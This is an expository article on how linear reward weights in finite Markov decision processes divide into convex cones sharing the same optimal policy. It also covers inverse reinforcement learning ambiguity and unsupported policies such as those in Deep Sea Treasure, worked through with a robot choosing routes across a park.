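# How linear reward weights divide into regions with the same optimal behaviour

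## Linear rewards, policies and feature counts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns to act in the way that collects the most reward over time. A reward function gives a number to each situation or action, higher for better. Designers often build this function as a weighted sum. They pick a few quantities that matter for the task, such as travel time or distance from a person, and multiply each by a weight that sets how much it counts. Such a reward is called linear, and part of its appeal is that anyone can read the list of weights. When the decision problem is finite, the possible lists of weights fall into regions, and the best behaviour is the same throughout each region.

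### Markov decision processes and policies

The Markov decision process is the usual model of acting step by step under uncertainty. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines a finite one as having a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. It also has a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

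Suppose a robot has to cross a park that its designers have divided into square cells. The state is the cell the robot is in, and the actions are the moves it can make from there. If the ground is dry, each move always leads to the intended cell. If it is muddy, a move might lead to the intended cell nine times in ten and to the cell beside it otherwise.

The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that is four steps away counts as about 0.66. Processes that run for ever usually need discounting or something similar, because otherwise the total reward could grow without limit. Roijers and colleagues note that when a process stops after a certain number of steps, the total is typically an undiscounted sum.

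A policy is a rule that assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each action. It is deterministic if it never randomises. The return of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, discounted if there is a discount. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return.

There are infinitely many policies, since action probabilities can take any value. Roijers and colleagues restate a classical theorem that a discounted process with a single numerical reward has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many such policies, so the search for an optimal policy can be limited to them. There can still be very many, since ten states with four actions each allow 4¹⁰, or a little over a million.

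### Features, weights and feature counts

A feature is a quantity computed from a state or an action, such as "one step taken" or "one grass cell crossed". Write φ(s, a) for the list of all feature values when the agent takes action a in state s. A weight vector w is a list of numbers of the same length, one per feature. The linear reward is their dot product, which means multiplying each weight by its feature and adding up the results:

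R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

The return of a policy π then takes a very simple form. Let sₜ and aₜ be the state and action at step t, let Σ stand for the sum over all steps, and let E stand for the average over everything random (the starting state, the transitions, and the policy's own choices if it randomises). Then

return of π = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] = E[ Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w · μ(π)

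The weights can move outside the sum because they are the same at every step, and outside the average because they are not random. The remaining term, μ(π), is the expected total of each feature under the policy. These totals are the policy's feature counts. Abbeel and Ng (2004) give this derivation for features of states in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and call the counts feature expectations.

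The feature counts depend on the policy, the transitions, the starting state and the discount, but not on the weights. Once a policy's counts are known, finding its return under a new weight vector takes one multiplication per feature and a sum, with no further simulation. Two policies with equal counts have equal returns under any weights, even if they behave differently.

Policies with nearly equal feature counts have nearly equal returns. If the counts of two policies lie within a distance ε of each other, their returns differ by at most ε for any weight vector of length at most 1. This is because the difference in returns is the dot product of the weights and the difference in counts, and a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. Abbeel and Ng built a learning method on this bound. A learner that closely matches an expert's counts does nearly as well as the expert under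 the expert's own reward, without having to identify the expert's weights.

Counts can be fractional. If each step counts −1, a walk of four steps has a count of −4 without discounting, but with γ = 0.9 the count is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about −3.44. The same discount changes the count for a nine-step walk from −9 to about −6.13. If an agent tosses a fair coin once at the start and then follows one of two policies to the end, its counts are the average of the two policies' counts.

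Research on decisions with several objectives starts with a vector reward, with one entry per objective, so the value of a policy is also a vector. In the linear case that Roijers and colleagues describe, a weight vector gives the relative importance of each objective and turns the value vector into a single number. This number is the same as w · μ(π), apart from the vocabulary.

### Why researchers use linear rewards

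Driving well involves trading off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, choice of lane and more. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for it. Engineers mostly adjusted such functions by hand until the behaviour looked right. It seemed easier to demonstrate the task and let an algorithm find the weights. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

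Robot learning still works this way. In one simulated scene from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a cluttered table. The relevant features are the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person and how upright the cup stays. The robot sums each feature over the whole movement, without discounting, and multiplies the totals by weights it has to learn from a human teacher.

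In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) give several reasons to keep the reward linear. The first is computational feasibility, an argument they trace to Ng and Russell. They add that linear rewards are easier to interpret and that some useful techniques depend on them, such as successor features, which stores expected feature totals so that an agent can evaluate an old policy under new weights. Their own method narrows down the weights by asking people to compare outcomes, and it uses geometry that makes sense only when the reward is linear.

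Brown and Niekum (2019) note in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the restriction is also milder than it looks, because the features themselves can be as complicated as the designer likes. Abbeel and Ng point out that with a separate feature for every state-action pair, a linear reward can represent any reward. But that list would be too long for anyone to read, and it is hard to find a few features that have plain names and still cover what people care about. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) notes this difficulty with hand-coded features and learns some additional features along with the weights. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) raises a similar concern about factory robots, whose users should not have to engineer new features for every task.

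If the features are good, the hope is that a person who knows the weights can foresee what the machine will do. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, give the example of a self-driving car that brakes suddenly to merge behind another car. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety far above efficiency would expect this, while other passengers may be frightened. Huang and colleagues argue that the passenger needs only a sound sense of the trade-offs, not the equation. They also point out that watching the car on an empty motorway reveals little about those trade-offs, since a cautious car and an aggressive one would both keep to their lane at the speed limit.

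Learned weights sometimes do read sensibly. One of the authors drove in Abbeel and Ng's simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. In the first style, avoiding collisions came first, and after that the driver preferred the right lane to the middle lane, the middle to the left, and any lane to leaving the road. The method produced these weights:

| Feature | Learned weight | Share of time, learned policy |
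|---|---|---|
| Collision | −0.0767 | 0.0001 |
| Off the road, left | −0.0439 | 0.0004 |
| Off the road, right | −0.0035 | 0.0764 |
| Left lane | 0.0077 | 0.0904 |
| Middle lane | 0.0078 | 0.2287 |
| Right lane | 0.0318 | 0.6041 |

The weights are in the same order as the driver's priorities. For a second style, in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was positive, at 0.2340. Abbeel and Ng remark that the values generally make intuitive sense, but that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights, because the method only has to match the feature counts. The left and middle lanes have practically the same weight, yet the right-hand column shows that the learned policy spent two and a half times as long in the middle lane. Presumably a car that dodges out of the right lane reaches the middle one first. The behaviour depended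 on the layout of the road as well as the weights, so it could not have been predicted from the weights alone.

A large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy. In the extreme case, all the weights are zero, so every policy has a return of zero and is optimal. When weights are learned from a teacher whose demonstrations pass a laptop at many different distances, the learner may conclude that the distance does not matter. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) shows that a learner cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether the teacher was indifferent to the distance or was too busy keeping the cup upright. A weight near zero is therefore ambiguous even when the feature's name is clear.

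### Four routes across a park

The park gives a complete example that is small enough to check by hand. The robot starts at one gate and has to reach another. Four marked routes join the gates, and the robot cannot turn back or change routes, so its only choice is which route to take from the first gate. There are therefore four deterministic policies, one per route. The ground is dry and every move succeeds. Rewards are not discounted, because every route ends.

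The two features are −1 for each step and −1 for each grass cell the robot crosses. With the minus signs, a higher feature value is always better and the weights can be positive, a convention Shi and Knox also use. Abbeel and Ng instead allow negative weights, as in the driving table, which gives the same rewards.

The cost of a route is its return with the sign reversed. Let the weight on steps be 1 and the weight on grass be r. We can fix the first weight at 1 as long as steps have some cost, because multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the routes by cost. As Shi and Knox put it, only the direction of the weight vector matters.

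| Route | Steps | Grass cells | Feature counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | (−4, −4) | 4 + 4r |
| B | 6 | 1 | (−6, −1) | 6 + r |
| C | 9 | 0 | (−9, 0) | 9 |
| D | 5 | 3 | (−5, −3) | 5 + 3r |

Route A goes almost straight across the lawn, while route C takes five extra steps to avoid the grass entirely. The other two routes fall in between. With r = 2, for example, route D has a total penalty of 11, made up of 5 for the steps and 6 for the grass.

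The number r is how many extra steps are worth taking to spare one cell of grass. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, suggest that showing people all the features and weights might be the most direct and complete way to communicate a reward. They also warn that people who understand every weight may still be unable to work out an optimal plan, though they raise this as a concern in designing an experiment, not as a result. Even with a reward as simple as the park's, a gardener who learns that r is 2 knows exactly how the robot values the lawn but not yet where it will walk.

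Which weights lead the robot to take each route? If the gardener has only watched the robot cross, what can they infer about the weights from its route?

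## Why each optimal policy holds over a cone of weights

Route B costs 6 + r, and it is optimal for the robot when no other route costs less. It costs no more than A when 6 + r ≤ 4 + 4r, which means r ≥ 2/3, and no more than C when 6 + r ≤ 9, which means r ≤ 3. It costs no more than D when r ≥ 1/2, which is true whenever r ≥ 2/3. So B is optimal for every r from 2/3 to 3. The same comparisons for A and C show that A is optimal for r up to 2/3 and C for r of 3 or more.

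| Route | Against the other routes | Optimal for |
|---|---|---|
| A | r ≤ 2/3 (B), r ≤ 5/4 (C), r ≤ 1 (D) | r up to 2/3 |
| B | r ≥ 2/3 (A), r ≤ 3 (C), r ≥ 1/2 (D) | r from 2/3 to 3 |
| C | r ≥ 5/4 (A), r ≥ 3 (B), r ≥ 4/3 (D) | r of 3 or more |

Route D has no row because no value of r makes it the cheapest.

Each threshold is the number of extra steps the robot takes per cell of grass it avoids. Taking B instead of A adds two steps and avoids three cells, or 2/3 of a step per cell. Taking C instead of B adds three steps and avoids one cell. A gardener who sees the robot take B can therefore conclude that its reward penalizes a cell of grass as much as between 2/3 of a step and three steps, but watching the same crossing again won't narrow that range.

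### One inequality for every other policy

The same comparison works for any decision problem with a linear reward. A policy p is optimal for a weight vector w when its return is at least that of every other policy q. Returns are weights times feature counts, so the condition is

w · (μ(p) − μ(q)) ≥ 0 for every policy q.

For B against A, the difference in counts is (−6, −1) − (−4, −4) = (−2, 3), so the condition is −2w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 0, where w₁ is the weight on steps and w₂ the weight on grass. In the (w₁, w₂) plane, the solutions are a line and everything on one side of it. The line passes through the origin because (0, 0) makes the left-hand side zero. With more than two features, the line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane, and the solutions form a halfspace. The region of p consists of the weight vectors that lie in all of these halfspaces.

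As in the park, only the direction of the weight vector matters, so if w satisfies the inequalities, any positive multiple of w does too. If two weight vectors satisfy them, so does their sum. A set with these two properties is a convex cone. In the park, B's region is the wedge between the ray through (3, 2), where r = 2/3, and the ray through (1, 3), where r = 3. If two designers propose different weights and both lead to route B, then any weighted average of the two also leads to route B.

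*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves that the cost functions that make a policy optimal form a closed convex cone even when states and actions vary continuously ("closed" means that the cone includes its own boundary). In a finite problem, the cone also has a finite number of flat sides, because p only has to be compared with the deterministic policies. Every policy, including one that randomises, has a list of the discounted frequencies with which it chooses each action in each state. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that this list is a weighted average of the lists for deterministic policies. The policy's feature counts are then the same weighted average of the deterministic policies' counts. So if p does at least as well as each deterministic policy, it does at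 least as well as every policy.

The list is finite but can be very long. For the ten states and four actions mentioned earlier, it has over a million inequalities.

### One inequality for every single change of action

Ng and Russell found a much shorter list, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses it to describe every reward for which a given policy is optimal. Instead of comparing p with whole policies, it compares p with small departures from p. Let μₚ(s, b) be the feature counts of an agent that starts in state s, takes action b once, and follows p from then on. The condition is

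w · (μₚ(s, p(s)) − μₚ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every state s and every action b other than p(s).

Each inequality describes a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, so the region is again a cone. There are at most (states) × (actions − 1) inequalities, or 30 in the example with ten states and four actions. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) gives a limit of (states) × (actions) because its list includes the comparison of the policy's own action with itself in each state, which always gives zero.

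The short list of inequalities is enough to show that p is optimal, even though it only rules out gains from changing one action once, and another policy may differ from p in every state and at every step. The proof applies the inequalities repeatedly. Suppose that p satisfies all of them, and let q be any other policy.

1. An agent follows q for one step and p afterwards. The inequality for the starting state and q's action there covers exactly this case, so the agent does no better than by following p throughout.
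2. Another agent follows q for two steps and then p. After its first step, it is in the position of the agent in step 1, and it would do at least as well by switching to p immediately. If it did switch, it would have followed q for one step only, and step 1 shows that this is no better than p.
3. The same reasoning covers three steps of q, then four, and so on.
4. Whatever happens after n steps counts for at most γⁿ times some fixed amount. With γ = 0.9 and n = 100, that factor is less than 0.00003. So the return from following q for n steps and then p gets as close as we like to the return of q itself, and q can't be better than p.

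If a combination of changes pays, then some single change must already pay.

The inequalities have to cover every state, including the ones that p never visits. For example, p might have an agent walk past a shop but, if it were ever inside, stand still until closing time. Going in is pointless if the agent then follows p, so the inequality for the pavement holds. Going in and buying something would be better than walking past, but only the inequality for the inside of the shop fails. Ng and Russell's condition is therefore that p is optimal from every state, which can be stricter than being optimal from the actual starting point.

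When the reward depends only on the state, the condition takes a form that many papers use. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state. Let Pₚ be the table of transition probabilities under p, with one row per state, and let P_b be the same table for an agent that always takes action b. With I for the identity matrix, the condition for state s is

(row s of Pₚ − row s of P_b) (I − γPₚ)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

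The product (I − γPₚ)⁻¹R lists p's return from each starting state. Multiplying it by a row of probabilities gives the average return from the next state onwards, so the inequality compares the average after p's action with the average after b. The reward in s drops out because the agent receives it whichever action it takes. Songhwai Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition this way. For a linear reward, R is a table of feature values multiplied by w, so each line becomes an inequality in the weights.

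### The six-cell grid

Brown and Niekum call the set of weights under which a policy is optimal its behavioral equivalence class, and they compute one for a grid with two rows and three columns. The top left cell is terminal. The top middle cell is grey, and the other five, including the terminal cell, are white. The agent can move up, down, left or right, every move succeeds, and γ = 0.9. One weight applies in white cells and the other in grey cells.

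In the policy that they study, an agent in the top right cell avoids the grey cell by going down, left along the bottom row and up to the end. This takes it through five white cells. The direct way takes it through a white cell, the grey cell and the final white cell. The detour is at least as good when

(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) × white ≥ (1 + 0.81) × white + 0.9 × grey.

Subtracting the terms that the two sides share and dividing by 0.9 leaves

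(1 + 0.81 + 0.729) × white ≥ grey, or 2.539 × white ≥ grey.

Without discounting, the number would be 3, because the detour replaces one grey cell with three white ones. Discounting makes it smaller because two of those three white cells come later than the grey cell would have.

The five cells in which the agent has a choice give fifteen inequalities. Brown and Niekum removed the redundant ones, leaving two: 2.539 × white − grey ≥ 0 and −white ≥ 0. The second is needed because a positive weight on white cells would make wandering forever better than finishing. In the bottom middle cell, the agent must also prefer going left to going up through the grey. This requires white ≥ grey, which the two remaining inequalities already guarantee.

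The agent's starting cell affects what an observer can infer about the weights. A demonstration that begins outside the top right cell and goes round the grey cell shows only that neither weight is positive and that grey is no better than white. Weights of −1 for white and −2 for grey fit this demonstration, but under them the optimal path from the top right cell goes straight through the grey cell, since −2.539 is less than −2. A demonstration from the top right cell determines the whole region. Brown and Niekum use this to teach a learner with few demonstrations, choosing ones that together give every inequality needed to define the region.

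All of this assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the zero in the inequality with a declared allowance, and keep every reward under which a demonstrator's return falls short of the best by no more than that amount. They then intersect the sets for all the demonstrators, so each new demonstrator can shrink the result but never enlarge it. The scale of the weights now matters, because doubling the weights doubles any shortfall. They therefore require the rewards to add up to 1. In the park, suppose the two weights add up to 1 and the gardener allows the robot's route to fall short of the best by up to 0.1. Seeing the robot take B then leaves any r from about 0.61 to 3.44, instead of 0.67 to 3.

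### Corners and the directions in which they stick out

Plotting the feature counts makes the regions easier to picture. Each route across the park is a point, with steps on one axis and grass on the other. If the robot may choose its route at random, it can also achieve any weighted average of these points. These averages fill a triangle with corners at A, B and C, and D lies inside it.

In general the achievable feature counts form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Karwowski and colleagues' result shows that the action frequencies form a polytope. Multiplying those frequencies by the feature values and adding up the results gives the feature counts, and this operation always turns a polytope into another polytope. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision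 Processes*, prove the corresponding result for processes judged by long-run average cost instead of a discounted total. Every corner of their polytope comes from a deterministic policy, but a deterministic policy need not give a corner, because the multiplication can move a corner of the frequency polytope to a point inside the polytope of counts.

If we draw the weight vector as an arrow, all points with the same return lie on a line at right angles to it, and moving the line in the direction of the arrow raises the return. As the line moves that way, it usually last touches the triangle at a single corner, which is the optimal policy. Turning the arrow a little tilts the line, but the line usually still last touches the same corner. A policy's region is the set of all arrow directions in which its corner is the furthest out, which is the same condition as the earlier inequality w · (μ(p)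 − μ(q)) ≥ 0. Geometers call this region the normal cone at the corner, and Kim and colleagues define their set of possible rewards in the same way, for a polytope of action frequencies.

If we allow negative weights in the park, so that the robot may like walking or trampling grass, each cone's angle is 180 degrees minus the triangle's angle at that corner. The sharp corners at A and C therefore have wide cones, of about 162 and 160 degrees, and the blunt corner at B has a narrow one of about 38. Together the three cones cover the full 360 degrees. The boundary between A and C runs in the direction (−4, −5), where the robot likes both walking and trampling grass and the two routes tie.

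The cones cover the whole space of weights. For any weight vector, at least one of the finitely many deterministic policies has the highest return, and the weight vector lies in that policy's region. If two policies p and q have different feature counts, their regions can overlap only on their boundaries. A weight vector in both regions gives p and q equal returns, since each must do at least as well as the other. Moving the weights slightly in the direction μ(q) − μ(p) would then make q strictly better than p, so the weight vector lies on the boundary of p's region and, by symmetry, of q's. Oh and Kim describe the result as a partition of the space of rewards, with one region for each policy that is strictly best for some reward.

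The corners are also why behaviour can stay fixed while the weights move. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) considers a set of achievable counts with a smooth boundary, like a disc. The weight vector is at right angles to the boundary at the optimal point, so each point on the boundary is optimal for only one direction of the weights. Each policy's region is still a cone, but it is a single ray, and even a slight turn of the weights changes the best behaviour slightly. In a finite problem, the best behaviour usually stays the same until the weights reach the edge of their region.

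Some deterministic policies, however, have a region with no width. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three cases for problems with one reward per state. They treat each inequality in Ng and Russell's list as a vector whose dot product with the reward must not be negative. If the origin is inside the convex hull of these vectors, only the zero reward makes the policy optimal. If it is on the boundary, some nonzero rewards do, but the policy always ties with another one. If it is outside, infinitely many rewards make the policy optimal, and under some of them it is strictly best. These cases correspond to a policy in the interior of the polytope, on its surface away from the corners, and at a corner it shares with no other policy. Komanduru and Honorio add that when the transition probabilities are estimated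 from data, the smallest error can move a policy from the middle case into either of the others, and no finite amount of data is certain to settle which case it is in.

### Weights that do not settle the behaviour

Since every policy is optimal when all the weights are zero, the regions all meet at the origin. An algorithm that only searches for weights consistent with the observed behaviour could return all zeros and be formally correct.

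Other weight vectors can be just as uninformative. If a process runs forever and every state and action gives the same reward, all policies collect the same total. Kim and colleagues point out that a constant reward therefore belongs to their set whatever the demonstrators did. Komanduru and Honorio's first case needs a small correction, because a constant reward also satisfies all of their inequalities, so zero is not the only reward that does. In the park, a constant reward would be informative because the routes end. A penalty of 1 for every step and nothing extra for grass makes the robot take the shortest route.

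A weaker version of the same problem appears in the driving table. The car was always in one of five positions (three lanes and the two sides of the road), so the shares of time it spent in them add up to 1. Adding 0.01 to all five position weights therefore raises every policy's return equally and, like scaling the weights, doesn't change how the car drives.

To avoid uninformative answers, Ng and Russell suggested looking for a reward that separates the observed policy from the others as much as possible. In the version that Komanduru and Honorio restate, the program maximises the sum over states of the gap between the policy's action and the next best action, minus a penalty for large rewards.

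On a boundary, behaviour is undetermined in a different way. At r = 2/3, routes A and B both have a total penalty of 6 and 2/3, as does any policy that picks between them at random, so the robot's route depends on how its program breaks ties. Brown and Niekum state that a learner loses nothing by adopting any weight vector from the teacher's region unless the reward is constant. Ties make this claim too strong. In the six-cell grid, a weight of 0 on white and −1 on grey lies in the region and gives a non-constant reward, but pacing between white cells for ever is also optimal for these weights. If the teacher's real weights are −1 and −3, pacing has a total penalty of 10, while the teacher's route from the top right cell has one of about 4.1. The guarantee does hold for weights in the interior of the region.

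Ties also caused trouble for an older teaching method by Cakmak and Lopes, which Brown and Niekum examined. The method picks demonstrations that shrink the learner's remaining region of possible weights, and it estimates the region's size by drawing random weight vectors and counting how many fall inside. If two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both, the two resulting inequalities combine into an equation, and the region flattens into a slice with no volume. None of the random vectors land in the slice, so the method estimates its size as zero and stops, although every weight vector in the slice is still possible.

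Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features. Even with ten million random vectors, the older method stopped after 8.45 demonstrated actions on average, and the learner then chose wrong actions in 18.6% of states. With their own method, which works directly from the inequalities, 17.16 actions were demonstrated and the learner chose wrong actions in 0.7% of states. They attributed the difference to the general difficulty of estimating volumes, so ties probably explain only part of it.

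Some policies differ only in states the agent never visits. If the agent always starts in the bottom right cell of the grid and goes left, left and up, what it would do in the top right cell doesn't affect its return. Karwowski and colleagues note that the action frequencies determine a policy only in the states it visits, and that its actions elsewhere are arbitrary. Comparing whole policies gives all the versions of this policy the same region, white ≤ 0 and grey ≤ white. Ng and Russell's list covers every state, so it gives the version that would avoid the grey cell from the top right only the smaller region with grey ≤ 2.539 × white. The versions that would go through the grey cell cover the rest of the region. In general, the region of a policy from a fixed start is the union of the regions that Ng and Russell's list gives to all policies that act the same way in the states it visits.

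Finally, two policies can differ in ways that matter and still have the same feature counts. Suppose the park's designers add a fifth route, E, which runs round the other side of a pond and, like B, takes six steps and crosses one cell of grass. B and E are the same point in the triangle, and both are optimal for every r from 2/3 to 3, so their regions overlap completely. If the gardener wants the robot to keep to one side of the pond, the reward needs another feature.

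## Behaviours that no weight vector makes optimal

Route D takes five steps and crosses three cells of grass. No other single route beats it on both features, because A crosses more grass and B and C are longer. But D costs less than A only when r is above 1, and less than B only when r is below 1/2. No r meets both conditions, so D has no region. D comes closest to being optimal at r = 2/3, where it costs 7 and A and B each cost 6⅔.

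A policy like D is unsupported, which means that no other deterministic policy dominates it, but it is optimal only when all the weights are zero. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. Roijers and colleagues call this relation Pareto dominance, and the policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. D is on the Pareto front of the four routes. If the gardener sees the robot take D, then either the robot is not optimal or its reward is not a weighted sum of steps and grass.

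### Tossing a coin between two routes

Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before each crossing to choose between A and B. On average it takes 5 steps, the same as D, and crosses 2.5 cells of grass, fewer than D. Its expected cost is the average of the costs of A and B. Whenever grass has any cost, that average is less than the cost of D, so at least one of A and B also costs less than D. If the robot instead takes A with probability 0.6, it averages 4.8 steps and 2.8 cells of grass, both lower than for D.

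Negative weights don't make D optimal either, because D lies inside the triangle of A, B and C. A robot that takes A five times in seven, and B and C once each, averages exactly 5 steps and 3 cells, the same as D. D's return is therefore a weighted average of the other three returns, so it can't be higher than the best of them under any weights. It equals the best only if all three tie, which happens only when both weights are zero.

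Any two policies can be mixed like this, and the mixtures fill the straight line between their two points. The achievable counts therefore form a convex set once policies may randomise, meaning that the set contains the whole line between any two of its points. Some mixtures are worse than a single policy. Tossing a coin between A and C averages 6.5 steps and 2 cells, which is worse than B on both features. Roijers and colleagues point out that only policies at neighbouring corners of the outer edge should be mixed.

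An agent that tosses a coin once at the start has to remember the result. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the set is also convex for policies without memory, which randomise afresh in each state. Suppose an agent in a room scores 1 on one feature for each step it stays and 1 on another when it leaves, with γ = 0.9. Always staying gives counts of (10, 0), and leaving at once gives (0, 1). An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step gets about (0.91, 0.91), which is on the line between the other two points but far from the middle. To get the same counts with a single toss at the start, the agent would have to choose staying with probability 1/11.

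### Deep Sea Treasure

The best-known example of unsupported policies is Deep Sea Treasure, a test problem that Vamplew and co-authors introduced in 2011. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes a submarine that starts in the top left corner of a grid of 10 by 11 cells, 60 of which it can enter. It scores −1 on the time feature for each one-cell move. When it reaches a treasure, it scores the treasure's value on the second feature and the episode ends. More distant treasures are worth more.

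*Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the values of the ten treasures in the original version as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124. The table below shows the shortest time to each treasure, and the average treasure that a submarine would collect in the same average time if it chose at random between the nearest and furthest treasures.

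| Steps | Treasure | Average treasure from mixing the two extremes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 28.3 |
| 7 | 5 | 42 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 9 | 16 | 55.7 |
| 13 | 24 | 83 |
| 14 | 50 | 89.8 |
| 17 | 74 | 110.3 |
| 19 | 124 | 124 |

The eight treasures in the middle are all unsupported, and most fall far short of the mixture. The best policy is to take the nearest treasure if the penalty per step is more than about 6.83 units of treasure, and the furthest one if it is less.

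Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this by training a learning algorithm with eleven pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. They used a discount of 0.9, whose effect on the totals matches the step counts above. The eleven runs produced only the two extreme policies. Shah and Jeewa suggest that weighted sums may be biased towards certain regions of the solution space. For linear weights, the geometry is enough to explain the result, and a finer grid of weights would have found no other policies.

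They also ran Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated options in each state instead of combining the features. It found every treasure except the one worth 24, which they count as a miss. But discounting reduces that treasure's value to 6.78 by the time the submarine arrives, while the treasure of 16, four steps nearer, is worth 6.89. The treasure of 24 is therefore not on the Pareto front at this discount, and the algorithm seems to have found the whole front.

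In *gTLO* (2022), a linear method on the original version also converged to the same two extremes, while a non-linear one repeatedly found nearly all ten policies. With different treasure values, linear weights found eight of the ten policies in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020), which attributes the missing two to weights that were not chosen carefully enough. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a map redrawn so that each treasure is optimal for about a tenth of the weight vectors, because the original offered only two policies to learn. A linear method's good score on Deep Sea Treasure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the treasure values.

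### Do unsupported policies matter?

Lu and colleagues argue that when algorithms fail to find good policies, linear weights are not the cause. The set of achievable values is convex when policies may randomise, although researchers had believed for more than a decade that it was non-convex, with parts that linear weights can't reach. Lu and colleagues show that every policy on the Pareto front of this convex set is optimal for some weight vector with no negative entries. D is not on that front because the coin toss dominates it, so on this view there is no reason to choose D.

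Almost every weight vector makes a corner, and therefore a deterministic policy, optimal. Policies between corners are optimal only if the weights have exactly the right angle, which nobody knows how to find in practice, and even a tiny error makes a corner the only optimum again. Even with the exact weights, the 60:40 mixture of A and B at r = 2/3 ties with every other mixture of the two, so someone would have to set the split separately from the reward.

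Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a term that, roughly speaking, rewards the agent for spreading its probability over several actions. The reward is then no longer a weighted sum of the original features.

Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) take the opposing view in *Divide and Conquer*, saying that users often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability. If the policies must be deterministic, the Pareto front can be non-convex, and linear weights then can't recover all of it. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where deciding by coin toss may be inappropriate. Röpke and colleagues concede that randomised policies can dominate deterministic ones, and that the front is convex if users allow randomised policies or have linear preferences.

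The two sides agree on the mathematics but differ over which policies to allow. Forbidding randomisation is not enough to make unsupported policies matter, though. If the gardener's preferences are a weighted sum of steps and grass, at least one of A, B and C is always at least as good as D, whether or not randomisation is allowed. Roijers and colleagues conclude that the full Pareto front is needed only when the policies must be deterministic, the preferences may be non-linear, and the users want a set of policies to choose from.

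Non-linear preferences arise easily. Suppose the lawn recovers overnight if the robot crosses three cells or fewer, but not if it crosses four. D is then the shortest harmless route, while the coin toss damages the lawn half the time, even though it crosses only 2.5 cells on average. Cassimon and colleagues distinguish between problems where the average over many runs matters, such as controlling traffic lights, and problems where a single run matters, such as searching for one good neural network design. With a weighted sum, the distinction makes no difference, because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages. For the lawn, whether the coin toss is an acceptable substitute for D depends on this distinction.

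A policy with memory can sometimes fill a gap without randomness. An example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from White has one state and three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the third action gives (10, 10), and no linear weights make it the best choice. Alternating between the first two gives about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both features. Similarly, the robot could take A and B on alternate days and match the coin toss on average, though this would still damage the lawn every second day.

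### What a designer can change

If the gardener wants route D, the designer has to change the features or the form of the reward, because no weights on steps and grass will produce it. Tuning r can be misleading, because a low r gives a route with too much grass and a high r gives one with too many steps, which wrongly suggests that some value in between would give route D.

A new feature can make D optimal only if D does better on it than the mixtures that beat it. Suppose the designers add the number of turns, and A has none, D has one and B has two. The coin toss also averages one turn, so D still has no region, whatever the weight on turns. Replacing the number of grass cells with its square doesn't help either, because D's value is 9 and the coin toss averages 8.5. With the cube, D's value is 27 and the coin toss averages 32.5, so D becomes optimal, but only if the weight on the cube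 is between 1/37 and 1/26 of the weight on steps.

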